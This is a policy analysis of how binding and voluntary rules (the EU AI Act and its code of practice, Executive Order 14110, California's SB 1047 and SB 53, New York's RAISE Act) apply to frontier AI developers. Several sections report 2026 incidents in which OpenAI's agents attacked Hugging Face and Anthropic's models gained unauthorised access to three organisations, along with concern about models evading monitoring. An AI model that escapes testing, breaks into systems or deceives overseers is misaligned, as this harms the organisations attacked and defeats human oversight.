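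Unfairness is a separate ground and requires no promise. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they could not reasonably avoid, and that its benefits do not outweigh the harm. This could apply to Amazon, Microsoft or a small developer that has never signed anything. Signing the accord adds the risk of a deception case, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less or use vaguer words.

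Whether the FTC would bring such a case is uncertain. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a leader of the Super Intelligence Force, so he helps oversee an agreement with some of the companies his agency may be investigating. He is well placed to know what they have done, but he might hesitate to prosecute companies over a pact that the President brokered. Duball points out that when Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC. But Trump and Ferguson have both said that the government will strictly enforce existing laws.

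State attorneys general could act even if the FTC did not. Most states have their own laws against deceptive business practices, and many allow fines for a first violation. In August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve documents about its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, because it might have broken state consumer protection laws.

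## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

In the European Union, developers of general-purpose AI models have legal duties whether or not they have made voluntary commitments. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for these models began to apply a year later. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. For models already on the market when the rules began to apply, enforcement starts only in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

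### How a model comes within the Act

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of tasks and can be built into many other products. The definition excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, an exception that became important in the summer of 2026.

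Because generality is hard to measure, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that this test is indicative, so a model above the threshold could still fall outside the definition if it does only one narrow job.

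This first threshold is low enough that many small companies could afford to train a model that passes it. By the usual formula, a model with 10 billion parameters passes it after about 1.7 trillion training tokens.

The second threshold is a hundred times higher and concerns "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission's examples include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Under Article 51, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. In December 2024 the Commission estimated in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing these models.

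Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission about such a model within two weeks after the model meets the condition or the developer learns that it will. Because a developer can estimate the computation in advance, the two weeks may start before training does. Early notice matters most for open-source models. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*, compliance measures may be harder to carry out once such a model is public.

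The developer can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission. It has to show that, although the model meets the condition, it "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. A developer might argue that most of the computation went into processing video and that the model is poor at coding and science. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its classification. The burden of proof is on the developer, which knows far more about the model than the officials do.

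### Models below the threshold

The Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's number of parameters, its training data and the computation used to train it. They also cover how many people and businesses use the model, how autonomously it can act and which tools it can use. Six months after the designation, the developer can ask for a reassessment, but only if it has new reasons.

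DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, shows why this power matters. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the threshold. Later training added to the total, but probably not enough to triple it. R1 could therefore compete with leading American models without being presumed to have systemic risk, and it would have been classified as having systemic risk only if the Commission designated it.

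Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Such a list is more useful to outsiders than a list of signatories because it identifies models as well as companies.

### Foreign developers and modified models

The Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, including the American and Chinese companies that a British parliamentary committee considered beyond the UK's jurisdiction. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer based outside the EU must first appoint an authorised representative inside it, which gives officials someone to contact. A developer can avoid the duties for a model by not offering it in the EU, much as Anthropic did not offer Mythos 5.1 in Britain.

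Many European companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, such a company becomes the provider of a new model, and takes on a provider's legal duties, only if its changes use more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If the original took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, a start-up adapting it would have to use more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP to become a provider, which would be a very expensive training run. If the start-up cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

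A company that passes this mark has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the one-third rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. When the original developer keeps training its own model, the result generally counts as the same model, and the developer's existing duties continue.

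The Commission's spokesperson said that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". That is reasonable for a company teaching a model insurance vocabulary. But the same rule could also exempt someone who removes the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model, because doing so takes very little computation. The guidelines therefore measure the size of a change better than its danger, although the one-third figure is only indicative and the Commission could perhaps treat such a case differently.

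### What smaller and open-source developers are spared

Developers of all general-purpose models must write technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53(2) exempts open-source models from the documentation duties if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and the weights and information about its architecture and use are public. A licence that forbids commercial use would not qualify.

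The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Developers of these models, open or closed, also have to meet the duties in Article 55. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion.

| Model | Documentation | Copyright policy and training-data summary | Systemic-risk duties |
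|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Usually no | Usually no | No |
| 10^23 to 10^25, closed | Yes | Yes | Only if designated |
| 10^23 to 10^25, open-source | Only if designated | Yes | Only if designated |
| Above 10^25, open or closed | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the developer successfully contests |

The Act has no revenue or staff threshold for model developers, so company size does not appear in the table. A company with ten employees and a closed model trained with just over 10^23 FLOP has the same basic duties as Google has for a similar model. Under one recital, compliance should take account of a developer's size, and small and medium-sized companies should have simplified ways to comply, which may reduce their paperwork but does not exempt them from the duties.

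The maximum fine is larger relative to revenue for small companies. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with €2 million in sales, that is more than seven years' revenue. For a developer with €20 billion in sales, the maximum is €600 million, or 3% of one year's revenue. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be very unlikely to impose the maximum on a start-up. Still, the Act protects small developers mainly through the computation thresholds, and a small company that trains a large model loses that protection.

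### The code of practice

The Act's duties are broad, so developers may be unsure how much testing is enough. The Commission published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to answer such questions. Independent experts wrote it after consulting companies, researchers and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, and its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for developers whose models have systemic risk.

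Under the safety chapter, as under the Seoul commitments, a company writes a safety framework and sets a level of risk in advance. Unlike the Seoul signatories, a company that signs this chapter has to submit its framework to the AI Office.

Signing the code is voluntary. Kroet (2025) reported on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. The page gives no reason for the shorter list. Eight of the 21 had also signed at Seoul: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The other 13 were AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and Writer.

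Many of the 13 are small European companies that probably have no model with systemic risk, so their signatures matter mostly for copyright and transparency. The European Commission says that most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed. That seems right for American companies, but no Chinese developer has signed, including those that make leading open-weight models.

### Refusing to sign

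Meta refused to sign the code, which its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. On the second point, Paul, Weiss quote the code as saying that it helps developers meet existing duties "without creating new ones". Both claims can be partly right. The code has no legal force over Meta, but officials who have approved one detailed way to comply will naturally compare other ways with it.

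xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and said the copyright provisions went too far. The Commission says xAI must therefore show that it meets the copyright and transparency duties through "alternative adequate means". Meta has to do this for all of its duties. In practice a non-signatory has to explain its own measures, and the Commission suggests comparing them with the code's to find any gaps. The company gains some freedom to choose its methods, but it gives up the lighter paperwork and greater legal certainty that the Commission offers signatories.

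A purely voluntary agreement doesn't bind a company that refuses it. When Meta had not agreed to let CAISI test its models, American officials could only keep asking. In the EU, Meta's refusal to sign the code of practice doesn't change its legal duties, and the AI Office can still demand documents from Meta and access to its models. Signing the code is a way for a company to prove compliance and doesn't determine whether the law covers it.

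Mistral signed the whole code after failing to publish the framework it had promised at Seoul. If it has a model with systemic risk, the code requires it to write a framework, but it is unclear whether it has done so. A developer can follow the code without publishing its full framework, so Mistral may have given one to the AI Office in private, and the public may know no more than before. Officials can check whether it has and, if necessary, order Mistral to produce the document, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments.

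### The first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request information, get access to models to evaluate them, require developers to correct problems or reduce risks, and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also restrict a model's sale or remove it from the market. The British committee wants a new regulator to have similar powers. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

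The Commission can fine a developer only if it acted intentionally or negligently. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the grounds include withholding information or model access as well as breaking the main rules. The Commission can therefore fine a developer for refusing to hand over a weak risk assessment.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came only weeks after a series of well-publicised security incidents at leading AI laboratories.

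One set of the Commission's requests for information covered safety, security, outside evaluations and how developers monitor models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission did not name the recipients or their countries, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*.

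The second set suggests that making a duty binding was not enough to make companies comply. The duty to publish a summary had applied for a year by then, but without enforcement. Some of the companies may have had only older models, for which the deadline is 2027. But the AI Office, unlike the organisers of a voluntary scheme, could demand an explanation from companies that had said nothing.

### The dispute over the summer's break-ins

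In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the unauthorised access that Anthropic's models had gained to three organisations. According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

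Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during testing. The Act's definition excludes models that a developer uses for research before putting them on the market. If that exclusion covers everything a company does with an unreleased model, the AI Office could do little about accidents inside a laboratory, however far the damage spread.

Good arguments support a narrower exception. The duty to notify the Commission can begin before a model is finished, so the Act clearly covers some unreleased models. Testing a model that is already on sale also doesn't turn it into a research prototype. And Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the Act, which suggests the company thought the duty to report incidents might apply.

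The Commission later asked both companies for more detail on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission does not seem to have found a breach or fined any developer under these rules by then. A case would be politically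 awkward because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

Under draft procedural rules from October, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine. Each of six kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. Rijo (2026) also notes in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers.

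### Cost, delay and an ageing threshold

European companies objected to the cost and timing before the model rules began. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. The Commission refused, and the model rules started on schedule.

The Commission later postponed another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring. These rules will now apply from December 2027, or from August 2028 when the AI is part of a regulated product. In its proposal to amend the law, the Commission said that consultations during 2025 had revealed problems with putting it into practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, so frontier developers gained little from it.

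The Commission's main answer to concerns about cost is that the code reduces paperwork and that the heaviest duties fall on very few companies. This is convincing for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP, who can already pay for an enormous training run, but less so for a small company just above 10^23 FLOP, which may need a lawyer to work out whether the rules apply.

The 10^25 threshold also becomes outdated, like any fixed compute figure, as computing gets cheaper and training methods improve. Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and in 2024 the Commission promised to monitor developments. The version of the law dated 27 July 2026 still had the original figure. A higher threshold would no longer cover developers whose models are no longer near the frontier, but it would also miss more models like R1,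 so the Commission would have to rely more on designating models one by one.

That would require staff who can test models and check developers' figures. In November 2026 several civil-society groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they asked for the capacity to verify claims about computation and test results. The Commission has appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Pour Demain had separately judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

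## US binding rules: the 2023 reporting order and the state laws

The United States has no federal statute like the EU's AI Act. Its binding rules for frontier developers have come from a presidential order that lasted less than 15 months and from state laws.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, three months after the first companies made their White House commitments. Section 4.2 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from developers of certain powerful models. The requirement applied to any company developing such a model or showing an intent to, whether or not it had made a voluntary commitment.

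The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from businesses to make sure industry can supply the national defence. Wilfully ignoring such a demand is a crime, though the maximum fine of $10,000 would mean little to a large developer.

The order covered "dual-use foundation models". These are general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model. The definition is hard to apply to a model that does not exist yet, but the order also set compute thresholds to use until Commerce chose its own. A developer had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as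 DNA.

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower. About 530 of the A100 chips in Heim and Koessler's example could reach it in a week at full speed, and a small company or a university could afford that many. The order therefore covered smaller developers in biology, the one field where its drafters seem to have thought a small model could be dangerous.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if they trained no models. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. A cluster at the threshold, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Officials would therefore know who could train a covered model in a few weeks, as well as who had reported plans to train one.

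Developers had to describe their training plans and the security around them, report who held the model weights and how they protected the weights, and hand over the results of red-teaming. But the order did not require developers to fix anything or wait for approval before a release. Until NIST issued guidance on red-teaming, a company had to report whatever tests it had conducted on the listed dangers, which could be very few.

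The order covered foreign developers only indirectly. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign customer that used their computers to train a large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

### The draft rule and its "zero to 15" companies

Commerce gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security. On 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. In September it proposed a permanent reporting system in the Federal Register (2024).

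Under the draft, a company would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, or any large cluster, that it planned for the next six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company that stopped this work would still have to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters.

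The draft applied to American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and anyone located in the United States. It could cover universities as well as businesses. A laboratory in Hangzhou or Paris with no American branch was not covered, however large its models were. The bureau left models trained on biological data to a separate survey, so the draft omitted the one threshold low enough to affect small developers.

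The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology companies. The estimate could be as low as zero because the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. Sixteen companies had signed the White House commitments by then. By that estimate, the binding rule would have covered no more companies than the voluntary agreement did, and perhaps none at first, though the number would have grown as developers trained larger models.

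Leaving out small companies also made the rule easier to adopt. American agencies must study how a proposed rule will affect small businesses unless they certify that it won't significantly affect many of them. Commerce certified this, reasoning that small businesses could not afford so much computing power. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies.

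The public would have learned little from the reports, because the Defense Production Act makes such information confidential. The voluntary commitments were more demanding on this point because they included public reporting.

### One signature

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with 77 other orders and memoranda (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The draft reporting rule had never become final. Companies that had answered the 2024 survey no longer had a duty under the order to update their answers.

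The list of cancelled actions does not include the voluntary commitments of 2023, and no later president or official seems to have withdrawn them. The commitments belong to the companies that made them, so the new administration had no presidential action to revoke, no office to close and no reports to stop. This does not show that voluntary promises last longer than binding rules, because a commitment can formally remain in place for years after a company has started to ignore it.

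The order was easy to revoke because it rested on one president's signature. The Defense Production Act is still law, and only Congress can repeal it, so a future president could demand similar reports under it. During the short time the order was in force, companies had to answer the survey, which the commitments could not require. The government kept the answers confidential, so it is hard to judge how useful they were.

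### SB 1047 and the veto

While Commerce was drafting its rule, California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, SB 1047. Its text is in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). The bill covered a model only if its training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The Institute for Law & AI described two ways to combine such tests, and requiring both is the narrower one.

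A training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when 10^18 operations cost one dollar. Above that price, the computation test determines which models the bill would have covered, and below it, the cost test does. If the price fell to 50 cents, a developer could have used up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered, and at 10 cents, up to 10^27. A state agency could have changed the computation threshold starting in 2027, but the $100 million threshold would only have risen with inflation. The bill would therefore have exempted developers with modest budgets indefinitely, even if those budgets could eventually pay for models far more capable than any that existed in 2024.

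The bill covered a company that adapted someone else's covered model if the company used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. This is close to the one-third rule that the European Commission adopted a year later, which has no cost test.

SB 1047 would have required covered developers to write a safety protocol before training began and build in a way to shut the model down completely. From January 2026, they would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It would have let a court decide whether the risk was unreasonable, whereas the Seoul signatories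 had promised to hold back a model whose risks passed a limit they set themselves.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards to a large model doing something trivial but none to a small one making critical decisions with sensitive data.

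The first objection describes a real weakness of any compute threshold. Newsom gave no example of a dangerous small model, but less than four months later DeepSeek released R1, which competed with American models on benchmarks even though the training run behind it used only about 3% of the bill's compute threshold. R1 was a general model, though, and its benchmark results do not show that it could cause the harms in the bill.

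It is less clear why the objection called for a veto, since a law that misses small dangerous models still covers large ones, and the veto left both uncovered. Newsom argued that false confidence could itself do harm, which is possible but hard to measure. Lawmakers could also have narrowed the gap by adding a separate, lower threshold for biological models to SB 1047, which had none. Biden's order, still in force at the time, included one.

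Newsom was open to binding rules. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing. After the veto, he convened a group of experts on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). In the group's report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues warned against relying on training compute alone.

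### The two tiers of SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations and adds a revenue test, so its main duties apply to fewer developers than a compute threshold alone would cover. It still concentrates on the largest models, which Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for doing.

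A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A developer that intends to use that much computation can come under the law as soon as the training run starts. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

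SB 53 covers only foundation models, so it excludes some models that SB 1047 would have covered. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A huge model built only to design proteins would probably not qualify, however much computation went into it. Newsom expressed concern about specialised models in his veto message, but SB 53 excludes even the largest of them.

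The law does not specify whether a small company becomes a frontier developer by fine-tuning a large open-weight model. The computation used to train the original model counts towards the 10^26 operations above which the result is a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computation, which suggests that the small company would qualify only if it performed more than 10^26 operations itself. On that reading, almost every company that adapts another developer's model is exempt.

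Open-weight developers get no exemption, and the definition of a frontier developer does not depend on where the company is based. A Chinese developer that passed the threshold and offered its model in California could be covered, although the state might struggle to collect a penalty.

| Duty under SB 53 | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
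| Publish a safety framework, follow it and review it yearly | No | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as intended uses and restrictions | Yes | Yes |
| Publish summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Yes | Yes |
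| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Refrain from punishing safety staff who report serious dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation | No | Yes |

The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists an internal reporting channel as a duty of every frontier developer, but the statute requires one only from large frontier developers.

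The last row matters most for smaller frontier developers, whose duties are only weakly binding. The penalty clause names only large frontier developers, so a company with $400 million in revenue has a legal duty to report a critical incident but faces no penalty under that clause if it hides one. Its employees can still go to court if it retaliates against them. The attorney general might also be able to use California's general law against unfair competition, which treats breaches of other statutes as unlawful business practices.

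The law makes part of the Seoul commitments binding on large developers. A company still chooses its own risk thresholds and safeguards, but it can now be penalised for breaking its own framework or lying about it. It may weaken the framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law sets no level of risk at which a company must stop, gives the state no power to test a model or delay its release, and omits the audits that SB 1047 would have required.

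The maximum penalty, $1 million, is also small relative to these companies' revenue. It is 0.2% for a developer just above the threshold and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion, although a company could be fined for several violations. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

California's legislators knowingly left some companies out of the law, with the stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They acknowledged in their findings that models from such companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. The Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, and must consider whether outsiders can check that a developer is covered. At present they often cannot, because private companies need not disclose their revenue or training compute, and the law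 does not require the state to publish a list of covered developers.

### The first year in California

The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, which had earlier tracked the Seoul commitments, made the first public accusation, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the dispute was over which safeguards its own framework required for such a model. According to Fortune (2026), the group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

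The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a breach would be "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to write its own safety plan, follow it and be honest about it. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but that does not show whether it opened an investigation. No public penalty seems to have followed by early December. But the complaint was possible only because the law had made OpenAI's framework enforceable.

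The summer's break-ins exposed a larger gap in California's law. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, citing Politico, reports that the law's disclosure and enforcement rules did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. OpenAI itself made the incident public.

The definition of a critical safety incident helps explain this. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The attack on Hugging Face did not cause harm on that scale. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Agents escaping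 from a test could perhaps fit that description, but a developer would have plenty of grounds to dispute it.

So if hundreds of a large frontier developer's agents broke into another company, the developer might not have to report the break-in as a critical incident, even though every part of the law covers that developer. OpenAI fought the earlier bill but has since asked California to make the law tougher. Besides any concern for safety, it has a commercial reason to want this, because it already discloses incidents that its competitors might not disclose.

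Large developers must assess the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its oversight, and must regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, so they may contain more than the public has seen. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly anonymised report on critical incidents, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblowers' reports.

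### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it used spending to determine which developers it covered. The act applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computation for training such models. It barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

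Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature's leaders agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amended law reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Both governors thus replaced a spending threshold with a revenue threshold and gave up the prohibition on unreasonably risky releases.

New York's law remains stricter than California's in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and penalties can reach $3 million for repeated violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the law. Developers had to begin registering in November 2026, but the main duties apply from 1 January 2027, so there is no record of enforcement to compare with California's. Registration could solve one of California's problems,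 because officials will have a list of companies that accept they are covered and can more easily question a developer missing from it.

Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, two years later than California's SB 1047 would have required them. Companies cannot drop these audits at will, as they can with audits under the White House accord. The law does not require audits of smaller developers.

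### A rich laboratory with little to sell

A well-funded laboratory with hardly any customers could be covered by a law that sets its threshold by spending but not by one that uses revenue. Suppose an independent laboratory in San Francisco raises $5 billion from investors. It spends $300 million to train a general-purpose model using 2 × 10^26 operations, and its sales in the previous year were $40 million.

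| Rule | How it treats the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Covered, with the same reporting duties as the largest developers |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered by every duty, including yearly audits |
| SB 53 | A frontier developer, but not a large one |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Covered, because it spent more than $100 million on training |
| RAISE Act as amended | Below the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties |
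| EU AI Act | Covered by the systemic-risk duties if it offers the model in the EU |

In California this laboratory could train one of the most powerful models in the world without writing a safety framework. If it released the model, it would have to publish basic facts, such as the languages the model supports, but no assessment of the model's risks. If it kept the model for its own research, it would not have to publish those facts either. Its revenue would be below the $47 million ceiling that the Commerce Department used in 2024 for small businesses in the closest industry category.

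Ownership can affect how SB 53 applies to a developer, because the law adds the revenue of the developer's affiliates to its own. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls or that share an owner with it. If a large technology company bought control of the laboratory, the parent's revenue would count. An investor's revenue would not count if it held only a minority stake, even one worth several billion dollars, unless the stake brought control.

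The duties also apply with a delay, because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year. If the laboratory launched a very popular product in February 2027 and earned $3 billion by December, it would become a large frontier developer only in January 2028. Its duties would begin almost a year after millions of people had started to use the model.

A revenue test is practical because companies already calculate their revenue for tax and accounting, and a young laboratory knows at the start of the year which tier it is in. The test also spares a university or non-profit that might obtain enough computation. But a laboratory that can afford a training run of this size can also afford to write down how it will handle the risks, so cost is a weak reason to excuse it.

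### Proposals in Congress

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some tasks in Trump's June 2026 order resemble those in Biden's, but oversight of models under the new order is voluntary.

In September 2025, the senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of covered systems would have to take part and supply information such as model weights and training data on request. A developer that released a system without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

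The bill would cover any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. The laboratory with $40 million in sales would have the same duties as Google, while R1 and every other model below the threshold would be exempt. Congress has not passed this bill or any other that would make frontier developers submit to testing or audits. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

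## Laws and proposals that reward voluntary cooperation

Some laws and proposals ease the burden of binding rules for developers that cooperate voluntarily. The EU's code of practice offers a small reward, since signing it makes compliance easier to prove but leaves the duties in place. In 2025 OpenAI asked American governments for much larger rewards, and California's legislature considered one before enacting something weaker.

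### What a developer gives and what it gets

A developer might have to sign an agreement, pass an audit or meet a published standard. A government agency or an approved private body then decides whether it has done so.

The relief can take several forms. With deemed compliance, authorities treat the developer as having met a law's requirements because it did something else. Protection from liability helps the developer in court if someone sues over harm from its model. Preemption, the American term for federal law overriding state law, frees the developer from a state's rules altogether.

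It matters a great deal whether a developer earns relief by signing an agreement or by meeting a standard, because a company can sign an agreement and then neglect it.

### OpenAI's two proposals

OpenAI made a broader proposal in March 2025, in a submission to the White House by its head of global affairs (Lehane, 2025). The Commerce Department would run a partnership with AI companies on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute. The government would learn about the companies' models and offer secure federal premises for testing. Participants would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption" from state rules on the security of frontier models.

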